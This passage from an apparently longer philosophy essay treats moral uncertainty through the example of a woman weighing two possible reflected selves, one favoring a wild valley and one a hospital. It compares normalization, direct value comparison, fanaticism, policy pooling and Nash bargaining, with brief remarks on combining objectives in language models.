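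The reply is that preferences between gambles can't give "cares less" a meaning. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three uses for a normalization. It could describe how values actually compare, override the true comparison so that values with enormous stakes don't control every decision, or provide a workable scale where no true comparison exists. The objection counts against the first use and makes the second hard to justify. It has little force against the third, because if there is no fact about how faint the serene self's preferences are, stretching them doesn't distort anything.

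Neutrality also gives a positive reason for equal say. Someone who is very confident in one set of values shouldn't regularly have to do things that are wrong by those values, whatever they are. A common scale chosen without regard to influence doesn't prevent this, as the example of average and total utilitarianism shows. Under equal say, how much a set of values influences the person's choices again depends on their credence in it.

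How convincing this is depends on what the woman's probabilities mean. If both selves are legitimate results of reflection and she wants a compromise between them, equal influence per unit of probability is reasonable, and the remaining dispute is about how to measure influence. If one self is right and she doesn't know which, she should care how much she would lose by getting it wrong. Giving them equal spread then amounts to guessing that the two possible mistakes are, on average, equally serious. She could defend the guess by saying she has no reason to expect either mistake to be worse. But she would still have to say whether she expects the ranges or the variances to be equal, and in the valley these give different answers.

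## Scaling by direct comparison of values

A normalization rule gives the woman's two selves equal influence regardless of how much each has at stake. She could instead try to compare their stakes directly. If losing the wild valley would matter more to self A than losing the hospital would matter to self B, k should be above 1, however their utilities are spread. Philosophers call this kind of judgment an *intertheoretic comparison* because they have mostly discussed comparisons between moral theories.

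People make such comparisons in ordinary speech. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Laura, who used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. Some theories also seem easy to compare. Suppose one kind of utilitarianism counts only humans, and another also counts animals at half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is then worth 100 on the narrow view and 500 on the wide one. It seems obvious that humans have the same value on both views, and that someone who starts counting animals will find more value in the world than before. Range scaling is inconsistent with both claims. If that world is the best option and an empty world the worst, range scaling sets their values at 100 and 0 on both views, so a human's value falls from 1 to 0.2 when animals are counted.

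### The case for scepticism

Some philosophers, including James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, argue that differences in value are never comparable across moral theories. Their most general argument is that if a theory is only a ranking of gambles, its unit of value is arbitrary, so comparing the size of that unit with another theory's is meaningless.

Another argument against comparing values directly starts from theories that are similar but still hard to compare. Prioritarianism resembles utilitarianism but gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. It might value benefits to the well-off as much as utilitarianism does and benefits to the badly off more, or it might value benefits to the badly off the same and benefits to the well-off less. Nothing in the two theories seems to settle which, and if theories this similar can't be compared,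 there is little hope of comparing utilitarianism with Kantian ethics.

Brian Hedden argues that even natural comparisons let one theory swamp another, as in the earlier case of average and total utilitarianism. Suppose one unit of average happiness is worth one unit of total happiness. A person then has to support a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness, unless they are more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism.

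MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases show only that some comparisons fail. They also deny that swamping counts against a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists did the calculations, this possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would have concluded that the destruction of the planet must be less bad than it seemed. This is a good answer to Hedden if one of the two views is true. The argument from arbitrary units is harder to answer, because anyone who compares two value systems has to find something in them besides their rankings of gambles.

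Jennifer Carr takes a different approach in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories*. According to Aboodi's reply, Carr doesn't defend or rely on intertheoretic comparisons, and claims that people can maximize expected value without them. Her approach might suit someone whose uncertainty isn't divided among complete theories, but the woman's is, because each of her reflected selves has a complete utility function with its own unit.

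### Shared anchors

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested finding two options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and using that difference as a common unit. To try this in the valley example, we have to suppose that the selves also care a little about other things, such as a weekly dinner with the woman's sister. Self A would accept a drop of up to 10 percentage points in the chance of a wild valley to keep the dinners, so they are worth 0.10 on her scale. To keep them, self B would accept a drop of up to 8 points in the chance of getting the hospital instead of no health care, so they are worth 0.08 on hers. If the dinners matter equally to both selves, then 0.10 of self A's units equals 0.08 of self B's, and k is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8.

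The woman could have used her piano playing instead, with a different result:

| Shared good | Worth to A | Worth to B | k | Score of q | Score of r | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinners with her sister | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.6 | q |
| Playing the piano | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.6 | r |

The two anchors can't both be right, because self A values the dinners and the piano equally, while self B values the dinners a third more than the piano. At least one of these goods must therefore matter more to one self than to the other, but we can't tell which from the utilities.

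Andrew Sepielli's version of the proposal failed for a similar reason. He suggested that if the ratio between two differences in value is the same in two theories, the sizes of those differences are also the same. MacAskill and colleagues test this by comparing a utilitarian with a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length. Annie and Betty have each lived 16 years and will live 9 more if someone saves them. In both theories, saving both girls is twice as good as saving one. Saving one is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. But if Annie and Betty have each lived 64 years, saving one is worth √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. Sepielli has since abandoned the proposal.

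The woman could use several minor goods together. The dinners and the piano add up to 0.20 for self A and 0.14 for self B, which gives k = 0.7 and a narrow win for r. This amounts to normalizing over a short list of goods, but it may still be better than normalizing over the options for the valley, because she can choose goods that her reflection was unlikely to affect.

In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney looks for classes of theories that share principles strong enough to support a comparison, rather than a method for comparing all theories. In *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017), he argues that comparisons should rest on the content of the theories, including the claims that explain their value judgments. For example, if one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, we should assume, other things being equal, that beauty matters equally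 in both.

Comparing values directly across theories can also lead to contradictions. Suppose someone divides their confidence among three theories. The first treats a unit of pleasure as worth a unit of knowledge, the second treats a unit of knowledge as worth a unit of beauty, and the third treats a unit of beauty as worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value in every theory, one unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure.

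Tarsney answers that a person with these views needs some further belief to explain why a good matters more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, since sceptics deny that anyone needs beliefs about how theories compare. The objection is fair if the aim is to refute the sceptic, but Tarsney's requirement is useful for someone who already accepts that comparisons are possible. If the woman thinks the piano would matter less to self B, she should be able to give a reason, such as that years of night shifts would leave B too tired to enjoy it.

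A theory that values two goods can also provide a rate for comparing theories that each value only one of them. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but is sure how they would trade off if both did. It seems reasonable for him to use that rate to compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only accomplishment. Similarly, a few runs of the woman's reflection might end in a self who cares about both wilderness and health care. If keeping the valley wild is worth 0.8 of a hospital to that self, she could set k at 0.8. She would have to assume that wilderness matters as much to this mixed self as to self A, and health care as much as to self B. That assumption could be wrong, because people devoted to one cause may well care about it more than people who divide their attention between two.

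Money is the most familiar anchor. Suppose self A would pay up to $20,000 to keep the valley wild, and self B would pay up to $25,000 to have a hospital instead of no health care. If a dollar matters equally to both, k is 0.8. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) criticizes a similar assumption in welfare economics, that an extra dollar adds the same amount to everyone's well-being, however rich they are. The woman's selves start with the same savings, but a self who cares about little besides health care will value money mostly for the health care it can buy. The value of a dollar therefore depends on the values she is trying to compare.

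### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues instead argue that amounts of value exist independently of any theory. We can then compare two theories directly, without needing a good on which they agree.

Their main argument uses *amplified theories*. One theory is an amplified version of another if it ranks all gambles the same way but puts more at stake in every choice. Suppose a woman believes that everyone's welfare matters, but that her relationships give the welfare of her family and friends additional value. She then becomes convinced that everyone's welfare has equal value. She could conclude that relationships add nothing, so her family matters less than she thought. Or she could conclude that she is related to all of humanity in the way that counts, so strangers matter more than she thought. Either way, she will rank every option by total welfare. But it would be fitting for her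 to feel disappointed if she reaches the first conclusion, and to feel a new connection to strangers if she reaches the second. Killing is also wrong for different reasons on the two views. And someone who gives 20% of her confidence to the higher-stakes view and the rest to a rival theory should act on total welfare more often than if she gave that 20% to the lower-stakes view.

If these really are two views, a theory is more than its ranking of gambles, and the argument from arbitrary units fails. To explain what else a theory includes, MacAskill and colleagues turn to a debate about mass. Comparativists hold that all facts about mass are facts about how objects' masses compare, so a universe in which everything had twice the mass would be no different from ours. Absolutists hold that each object has a mass of its own and that the comparisons follow from these masses, so the doubled universe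 would be different. MacAskill and colleagues are absolutists about *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for an option. They hold that an option has a certain amount of it if one theory is true, and perhaps a different amount if another is.

The account explains how comparisons could be true but gives little help in finding out which ones are. Every theory has infinitely many amplified versions, and a person has to divide their confidence among them using intuition and argument, as in the rest of ethics. If the woman is unsure of k, the average also depends on which unit is held fixed, as it did with the human and the chicken. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.2. It averages 0.8 in self B's units, which favors q, but in self A's units the average corresponds to k = 0.6, which favors r. A universal scale would give each self's unit a definite size, but she would have to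 know whether she is unsure about the size of A's unit, B's unit or both.

Tarsney raised the related problem that two people could spread their confidence across theories in the same way, except that every theory one of them considers is an amplified version of the other's. Nothing either of them did would show the difference. MacAskill and colleagues accept this possibility but answer that the amounts of value that actually exist determine which version a person has in mind.

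They also assume objective moral facts, and don't claim that their account works on other views. The account therefore fits the hidden-answer reading of the woman's probabilities best. If both selves are legitimate results of her reflection, and an option is good only because a self values it, there is no independent amount of value for the scale to measure.

### Judgments about what to choose

Ross also suggested that a person's comparisons between theories come from judgments about what to do under uncertainty, a view that John Broome and the philosopher Stefan Riedener endorse. If it is right to follow a theory with a 10% chance of being true over one with a 90% chance, the first theory must have at least nine times as much at stake.

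The woman can apply this by asking how likely self A would have to be for q and r to be equally good choices. If that probability is *t*, k equals the threshold for averaging, 0.5 × (1 − *t*) / *t*. If *t* is about 0.385, k is 0.8, and if *t* is about 0.455, k is 0.6.

MacAskill and colleagues object that this puts "the cart before the horse". They describe Kate, who is 80% confident in common-sense views about spending and 20% confident in Peter Singer's view that she has strong duties to help people in extreme poverty. It seems right for her to donate, but only because so much more is at stake if Singer is correct. Kate's judgment about what to do depends on a comparison she has already made, so it can't make the comparison true.

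This is a strong objection to the view as an explanation of what comparisons are, but it has less force against using such judgments as evidence. A person may be surer about some choices than about any exchange rate, and can use the easy choices to estimate k for the hard ones. In the valley, though, the woman is trying to decide between q and r at a probability of 0.4. To set *t* at 0.385 or 0.455, she would already have to know how she would choose at probabilities very close to 0.4.

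### Two selves of one person

Comparing values between the woman's selves could be easier than comparing them between two moral theories or two strangers. Both selves would remember the same childhood and sister, and feel disappointment with much the same brain. Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with first raising, in 2015, the problem of comparing utilities between a person's selves, and argues that it can be solved.

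In his view, the strength of a desire is a real psychological quantity. Stronger desires cause stronger hopes, greater disappointment and more willingness to take big risks. Preferences between gambles measure that strength, but they can give a wrong reading, as a thermometer can. If that is right, a self has desires of a certain strength as well as a ranking of gambles, and the serene self who barely minds what happens to the valley really does care less than self A. But the other signs of a desire's strength can also be misleading. One of Sepielli's proposals compares theories by how strongly a person would be disposed to blame someone under each. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because the person might be depressed if one theory were true, and so less disposed to do anything. Similarly, a self worn out by a winter of nursing might feel everything less keenly without valuing it less.

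Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who could become a police officer or a conservation officer. She expects that police work would make her value conformity more. Ross's method requires something she would value as much after this change as before. Even chocolate ice cream doesn't meet this requirement, because a full description of any outcome includes her career, and the change in her values affects how much she values every such outcome. Her later self would value eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer more than her present self does, because her later self would value life as a police officer more.

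The difference in value between two options may stay the same. Eating chocolate instead of vanilla, for example, could add as much to her life after the change as before. This fixes the unit, which is enough when the person's choice doesn't affect which self she becomes. Otherwise the zero point matters too. Suppose k is 0.8 and the woman's choice would influence her reflection. Self A has a probability of 0.6 if she chooses q but only 0.2 if she chooses r. Option q then scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, and r scores 0.8. If we raise all of self A's utilities by 0.5, measured in self B's units, q gains 0.3 and r gains only 0.1. Option q then scores higher, at 0.98 to r's 0.9, although none of A's preferences has changed.

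Pettigrew proposes the *matching intervals* solution to fix both the unit and the zero point. Aneri compares how much the value she gives one outcome has changed over time with how much two outcomes differ in value for her now. For example, she might judge that the value she gives to life as a police officer with chocolate ice cream has changed by as much as that life now differs in value for her from the same life with vanilla. Two suitable judgments of this kind put her earlier and later values on the same scale.

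The method suits selves who follow one another, since the later self can remember the earlier one. Self A and self B could not remember each other, but both would remember the woman as she is now. If both judged that the dinners with her sister matter exactly as much as they used to, she could infer that the dinners matter equally to both. Any errors would add up, however. If each judgment could be wrong by 10% in either direction, k could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.98, a range that includes the threshold of 0.75. She would also have to predict these judgments before becoming either self, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that some changes are too deep for people to imagine what they will be like afterwards.

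If the woman could imagine being each self, she could form the preferences that Harsanyi's impartial observer needs. These *extended preferences* cover who one is as well as what happens. Greaves and Lederman think they make sense, and suggest that we could use them to compare "preference-slices" of one life, the periods in which a person's preferences stay the same. But they conclude that extended preferences are a poor basis for comparing well-being between people.

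One difficulty is that people's extended preferences differ too. In an example from Broome, Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values a high salary. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves banking, and Neil would rather be the banker. Harsanyi thought such differences would disappear if each life's description included the causes of the person's tastes. But Olga and Neil would still disagree, because Olga's upbringing also shaped what she thinks of being a banker with a banker's upbringing.

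Olga may even think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would want them frustrated. Greaves and Lederman use this to set a trilemma for anyone who wants to base well-being entirely on preferences:

- If we count Olga's preferences about Neil's life, the resulting account of well-being can conflict with what Neil wants for himself.
- If we count a comparison between people's lives only when everyone's extended preferences agree, hardly any comparisons will be left.
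- If we require ideally rational people to agree, preferences and facts about well-being depend on each other in a way that leaves neither with a clear foundation.

We could instead combine the differing extended preferences by some rule. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) shows that this leads to a problem much like Arrow's. It recommends giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that normalization also violates.

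The woman can avoid part of this difficulty by relying on her present extended preferences alone, because she needs a guide to her own choice rather than an objective ranking of well-being. But those preferences come from her unreflected values. If she loves wild places a little more today than she would on reflection, she will probably prefer being self A, which will raise k.

### Fanaticism

Direct comparison puts no limit on the exchange rate. Suppose a new reflected self, self C, has a probability of only 0.001 and cares about nothing except option s, the small clinic in the valley, which she rates at 1 and everything else at 0. One of her units is worth 1,000 of self B's. Selves A and B keep nearly all the remaining probability in the old proportions, and k is 1. In self B's units, the averages are about

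q: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

s: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.3

Option s wins easily, although q is better for self A and just as good for self B. Option s would still win if self C had any probability above 0.0004. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when a very unlikely set of values determines the decision because the stakes are enormous according to those values.

Anchors can easily produce a self like this. The dinners with her sister are worth 0.08 to self B. If self C is so obsessed with the small clinic that the dinners are worth only 0.00008 on her scale, and the woman assumes that the dinners matter equally to both selves, then one of C's units is worth 1,000 of B's. A self therefore gets more influence the less she cares about everything else. The woman should be very suspicious of an anchor that gives a self so much influence, because C may merely have stopped caring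 about her sister, rather than come to value the clinic enormously.

Averaging fails when the stakes are infinite. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost sure of utilitarianism, but has a little confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If lying is infinitely bad on that theory, any confidence in it makes the lie's expected value minus infinity. But Doug should also have a little confidence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely bad. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so none has a defined expected value.

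Ross suggested either accepting what the fanatical theory recommends or giving such theories a probability of practically zero. MacAskill and colleagues reject both options. They point out that the same problem arises for ordinary uncertainty, for example about whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and they expect one solution to work for both kinds of uncertainty. They also note that the size of the stakes depends on the anchor. If utilitarianism and absolutism agree about the badness of a lie instead of the value of a life, saving ten people becomes enormously important under utilitarianism. Doug would need only a little confidence in this second comparison for lying to be the better choice, though MacAskill and colleagues find it less natural than the first.

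Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define the problem formally. Their example is a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. The right room contains one person, and the left has a 50% chance of containing four. Under utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.99, going left is worth −1 and going right −2. Under a theory of strict duties, which has a credence of 0.01, the values are −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, as the theory of strict duties requires, despite that theory's 1% credence.

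In their definition, a group of theories is *dominant* if the overall ranking of the actions matches the ranking based on that group alone and differs from the ranking based on all the other theories. A rule is fanatical at a threshold *c*, which must be below 0.5, if we can add new theories with a total credence of at most *c* that become dominant, whatever theories and actions we start with. The definition requires this for every starting point because even a sensible rule may let an unlikely theory break a tie. A rule that is fanatical at every such threshold, however small, is *Pascalian*, after Pascal's wager.

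Szabo and colleagues prove that weighted averaging is Pascalian. So is choosing the option whose lowest rating is highest, which ignores credences altogether. They propose two alternatives:

- The *trimmed mean* sorts the theories by how highly they rate an option, removes theories from each end up to a fixed share of the credence, and adds up the weighted ratings of the rest. If the share is 0.1, the rule isn't fanatical at any threshold up to 0.1, but it is at every higher one.
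- The *median* rates an option at the value that has no more than half of the credence above it and no more than half below. It isn't fanatical at any threshold.

Both rules remove self C's control over the valley. Trimming a share of 0.1 discards her rating of s, so the score of s falls to about 0.3 and q wins with 0.7. The median gives r a score of 1, q and s 0.5, and p 0, so r wins, but only because self B has more than half of the probability. The median would ignore self A even if k were 1,000. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and think a moderate amount of trimming is probably the best compromise.

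A weakness of trimming is that the result depends on how the woman groups her reflected selves. If we leave out self C and set k to 0.8, as it was when the dinners were the anchor, the rule trims neither A nor B because both are too probable, and q wins by 0.62 to 0.6. If the woman then divides self A into five almost identical selves, each with a probability of 0.08, the rule trims one of them from the top of the ratings for q. This lowers q's score to 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.556, so r wins.

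## Multiplying instead of adding

The woman could keep all her selves' ratings instead of trimming them, and multiply. She could multiply either the probabilities with which her selves would choose each option or the amounts by which each self would gain. Multiplying choice probabilities is another way of adding utilities, so it still needs an exchange rate. Multiplying gains avoids this, but it needs a zero point for each self and conflicts with expected utility theory.

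### Multiplying choice probabilities

Suppose the woman's helper asks each reflected self to choose among the four options many times, in slightly different circumstances. Each self usually, but not always, picks what she likes best. A common model sets the probability of picking option *x* proportional to exp(β × u(x)), where β (beta) measures how consistently the self follows her preferences. She picks at random if β is 0 and almost always picks a favorite if β is very large.

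Each self then has a *policy*, a list of probabilities for the options. We can combine the policies by logarithmic pooling, as we did with endpoint distributions, except that the probabilities now belong to options instead of selves. If the weights wᵢ sum to 1, the result follows in three lines:

1. Self *i*'s policy is πᵢ(x) = exp(β × uᵢ(x)) / Zᵢ, where the constant Zᵢ makes the probabilities sum to 1.
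2. Raising each policy to its weight and multiplying gives exp(β × [w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)]), divided by a constant.
3. Rescaling gives π(x) = exp(β × U(x)) / Z, where U is the weighted sum of the selves' utilities.

The pooled policy is the same as that of a person whose utility function is the weighted sum. Pooling choices logarithmically is therefore equivalent to averaging values linearly. The table compares the result for the valley, with β = 10 and k = 1, to a linear pool in which each self picks her best option and self A splits her tie evenly.

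| Option | Self A's policy | Self B's policy | Weighted sum of utilities | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool of best choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| q | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| r | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| s | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 |

The logarithmic pool favors q even though self B would hardly ever choose it, because self A is far less likely to choose r than self B is to choose q. The linear pool amounts to letting a random dictator choose. It gives p a probability of 0.2, even though both selves would accept moving all of that probability to q. We can't pool the selves' best choices logarithmically, because one self or the other gives each option a probability of zero.

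Assuming that both selves have the same β still sets an exchange rate between them. If self B's β were 20 instead of 10, the pool would give r a probability of 0.88 and q only 0.12, the same result as doubling every number in self B's column. In general, k is self A's β divided by self B's. The woman could estimate each β by watching how consistently each self chooses, but this would give a more consistent self more influence, even though a careless or tired self may care just as much about the valley as a careful one.

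The pooled probabilities also change when an option is duplicated. At k = 0.8, q is the most likely option, with a probability of 0.52 against 0.43 for the hospital. If the architect offers two hospital designs that both selves consider equally good, the hospital's total probability rises to 0.60 and q's falls to 0.37. The woman can avoid this by choosing the option with the highest weighted sum, but then she no longer needs the policies.

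Engineers use the same identity to combine several goals for a language model. They often train a model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving too far from the original model. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) shows that, under this penalty, the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted product of the best policies for the separate rewards. Engineers can therefore train one model for each goal and combine them afterward. *MATO* (2026) also multiplies weighted distributions, one for each objective, and includes a fixed distribution in the product to keep the output stable. The result still depends on the scale chosen for each reward.

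### Whether every agent can gain

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) study when agents benefit from being combined. They model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and measure how much it values an outcome by the log of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because neural networks are usually trained to maximize log-probability. An agent gains from a pool if its average log-probability is higher when outcomes are drawn from the pooled distribution than when they are drawn from its own.

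They prove that two agents with different distributions over only two outcomes can't both gain from a logarithmic pool. With three or more outcomes, every agent in a group can gain, for suitable distributions. With linear pooling this never happens, however many outcomes there are. The reason is visible in their formula for agent *i*'s gain:

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and D is the divergence between the pool P and the agent's own distribution. Because D is never negative, an agent can gain only if the pool is less spread out than its own distribution. But a linear pool is always at least as spread out as its members are on average, so the agents can't all gain.

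For example, suppose two selves each give q a probability of 0.8. One gives p 0.19 and r 0.01, and the other gives p 0.01 and r 0.19. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives q about 0.90 and p and r about 0.05 each. Each self's average log-probability rises from −0.54 when weighted by its own distribution to −0.51 when weighted by the pool. The linear pool leaves q at 0.8 and gives p and r 0.1 each, which lowers the average to −0.81.

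Lee and colleagues also prove that some groups of agents can't all gain under any weights. Even when an agent does gain, the smaller agents that make it up may lose. Selves A and B can't both gain, at least at β = 10 and the weights used above. Self A's expected utility falls from almost 1 under her own policy to 0.73 under the pool, and self B's falls from 0.99 to 0.61. This is unsurprising, because each would almost always get a favorite option if she decided alone. In this model, pooling benefits everyone only by making somewhat random agents more decisive about things they agree on. For selves who disagree, it seems more useful to compare a compromise with what would happen if they failed to reach one.

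### The Nash product

The economist and mathematician John Nash made this comparison the basis of his theory of bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational people who could cooperate in several ways, each of whom knew what would happen without an agreement. We can call that outcome the *fallback*. In modern terms, Nash required the agreement to meet four conditions:

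- *Scale invariance:* changing the unit or zero point of either person's utilities makes no difference.
- *Efficiency:* no other available agreement is better for both.
- *Symmetry:* if the two people's situations are exactly alike, they gain equally.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* removing options that the two people wouldn't have agreed on doesn't change the agreement.

Nash's last condition has the same name as one of Arrow's, but it concerns changes to the list of options, while Arrow's concerns changes in preferences.

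Nash proved that if the available agreements include lotteries, only one rule meets all four conditions: choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over the fallback. To see why, we can choose units so that both gains are 1 at the agreement with the largest product. Then no available agreement has gains that total more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that agreement, and the first agreement otherwise, would have a product above 1. Suppose we add options until the available gains fill a large symmetric region where the total is at most 2. Symmetry and efficiency require gains of 1 and 1 in this larger problem. By the fourth condition, removing the extra options doesn't change the agreement.

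Reflected selves with different probabilities aren't in symmetric situations. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, therefore use a weighted version, in which each gain has the probability of the corresponding value system as its exponent. For the valley, the woman would maximize

(u_A − d_A)^0.4 × (u_B − d_B)^0.6

where d_A and d_B are the utilities of the fallback. Suppose first that the fallback is each self's worst outcome, so that both are 0. A lottery that gives q with probability *x* and r otherwise is worth *x* to self A and 1 − 0.5x to self B. The product is largest where

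0.4 / x = 0.3 / (1 − 0.5x)

which gives x = 0.8. The best plan is a lottery with an 80% chance of q and a 20% chance of r, worth 0.8 to self A and 0.6 to self B. Its product is 0.673, against 0.660 for q alone and 0 for r alone.

Doubling the numbers in self B's column multiplies every product by the same amount, so the chosen plan stays the same. Splitting self A into five identical selves with a probability of 0.08 each doesn't change the plan either, because five identical factors with exponents of 0.08 multiply to one factor with an exponent of 0.4. The rule therefore avoids the grouping problem that affects trimmed averages.

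The rule does imply an exchange rate, but the rate depends on the situation. Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classifies Nash's solution as a *collective* normalization, in which the scale for one set of values depends on the other sets and their probabilities. In the valley the implied k is 0.75, the rate at which q and r have the same average. If self A's probability were 0.3, the implied k would be about 1.17. So the less likely self A is, the more each of her units counts, which partly offsets her lower probability. This seems reasonable for a compromise, but it would be strange as an estimate of how much is at stake for her.

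Other rules also give the same answer whatever the units. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's independence condition with one about what happens when new options let someone gain more. Their solution gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could gain. With the worst outcomes as the fallback and no weights for probability, the woman would choose q two-thirds of the time, which gives both selves two-thirds of their possible gain. Under Nash's unweighted product, she would always choose q.

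### Choosing the fallback

Two people who can't agree on a price have an obvious fallback, which is that no sale takes place. The woman's selves don't actually negotiate, so no fact settles what would happen if their talks failed. The choice of fallback has a large effect on the weighted Nash product:

| Fallback | Worth to A | Worth to B | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each self's worst option | 0 | 0 | 80% q, 20% r |
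| Each self's worst undominated option | 0 | 0.5 | 40% q, 60% r |
| Option s | 0 | 0.5 | 40% q, 60% r |
| Random dictator, if A would pick q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40% q, 60% r |
| Random dictator, if A would pick p | 0.4 | 0.6 | 56% q, 44% r |
| Option p | 1 | 0 | q for certain |

With s as the fallback, self B can't get less than a small clinic, so she needs a deal less and gets her way more often. The plan matches the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that this match always occurs when two value systems rank two options in opposite ways and the fallback is as bad for each system as the option it ranks lower. With p as the fallback, self A already has everything she wants and would reject any chance of a hospital in the valley.

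If each self's fallback is its worst option from the full list, the plan depends on options that nobody would choose. Option p sets self B's fallback at 0, and removing it changes the best plan from 80% q to 40% q. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with Abdullah, who must choose among four grant applications and is unsure whether only humans matter or all sentient animals do. One application proposes injecting rats with random chemicals, which is dreadful if animals matter and useless if they don't.

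| Application | Value if all animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah finds the two views equally likely. If the fallback is the worst of all four options on each view, the products of the gains are 600 for cash and 585 for eradicating the disease, so he should give cash. If the fallback is the worst undominated option on each view, the products are 0 for cash and 45 for eradicating the disease, so he should eradicate the disease. The terrible proposal about rats shouldn't affect his choice between cash and eradicating the disease, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to use only undominated options. Normalization by range has the same weakness and the same remedy.

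In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) base the fallback on ownership instead. They imagine that each moral theory owns a share of a person's resources equal to its probability, and can either use its share as it likes or trade with the others. A donor torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens would split the money in proportion to the probabilities of the theories favoring each. They think many people would do this anyway.

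Trade between theories matters when acting on each one separately would cancel out. In one example, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favors creating more happy people and one that condemns creating anyone. If she split her money between the theories, half would fund fertility treatment and half would fund contraception, which would be no better than doing nothing by either theory. Giving all of it to a charity that supplies bed nets against malaria would be better by both, so that is the outcome of a bargain between them.

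When the options can't be divided, each theory gets a lottery ticket that gives it a chance of making the decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open whether the person should hold the lottery or just choose the option that would be likeliest to win it after any deals. In the valley, the result of the second version depends on how self A would break her tie between p and q. If she would use her ticket on q, no deal can improve on a 40% chance of q and a 60% chance of r, so the woman chooses r. If self A would use it on p, both selves gain by agreeing on a lottery that favors q. Their theory uses Nash's unweighted product, since the tickets already reflect the probabilities, and this gives q a 60% chance, so the woman chooses q. A theory of property rights can explain why each self starts with a ticket, but not how an indifferent self would use hers.

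### Geometric rationality

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, mixing in a third gamble never changes how two others rank, so a lottery can't be better than all of its possible results. The Nash product violates this in the valley by ranking the 80% lottery above both q and r. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* attributes this preference for lotteries to multiplying utilities. Suppose one option gives two selves utilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each option has a product of 0, but an even lottery between them gives each self an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25.

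The mathematician Scott Garrabrant accepts the conflict and rejects the axiom. He uses the term *geometric rationality* for methods that maximize a weighted geometric average, as the Nash product does. One of his arguments for these methods is that they reconcile two attractive aims, making the total as large as possible and making the worst-off party as well off as possible. Both aims require a common scale, and with a suitable fallback there is always a scale on which the Nash solution achieves both. In the valley, we can divide self A's utilities by 0.8 and self B's by 0.6, which makes the 80% lottery worth 1 to each self. No option or lottery has a weighted average above 1 on this scale, so none can give both selves more than 1.

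Garrabrant also points out that the same pattern appears in betting and forecasting. Gamblers who use the Kelly rule to decide how much to stake maximize the geometric average of their wealth, which stops them from risking everything on one bet. A standard way to score forecasts uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it also favors the highest geometric average of those probabilities. These parallels make the method less arbitrary, but a gambler's wealth has a natural zero, which is having no money. The woman has to choose a zero for each self, and the table of fallbacks shows how much the result depends on that choice.

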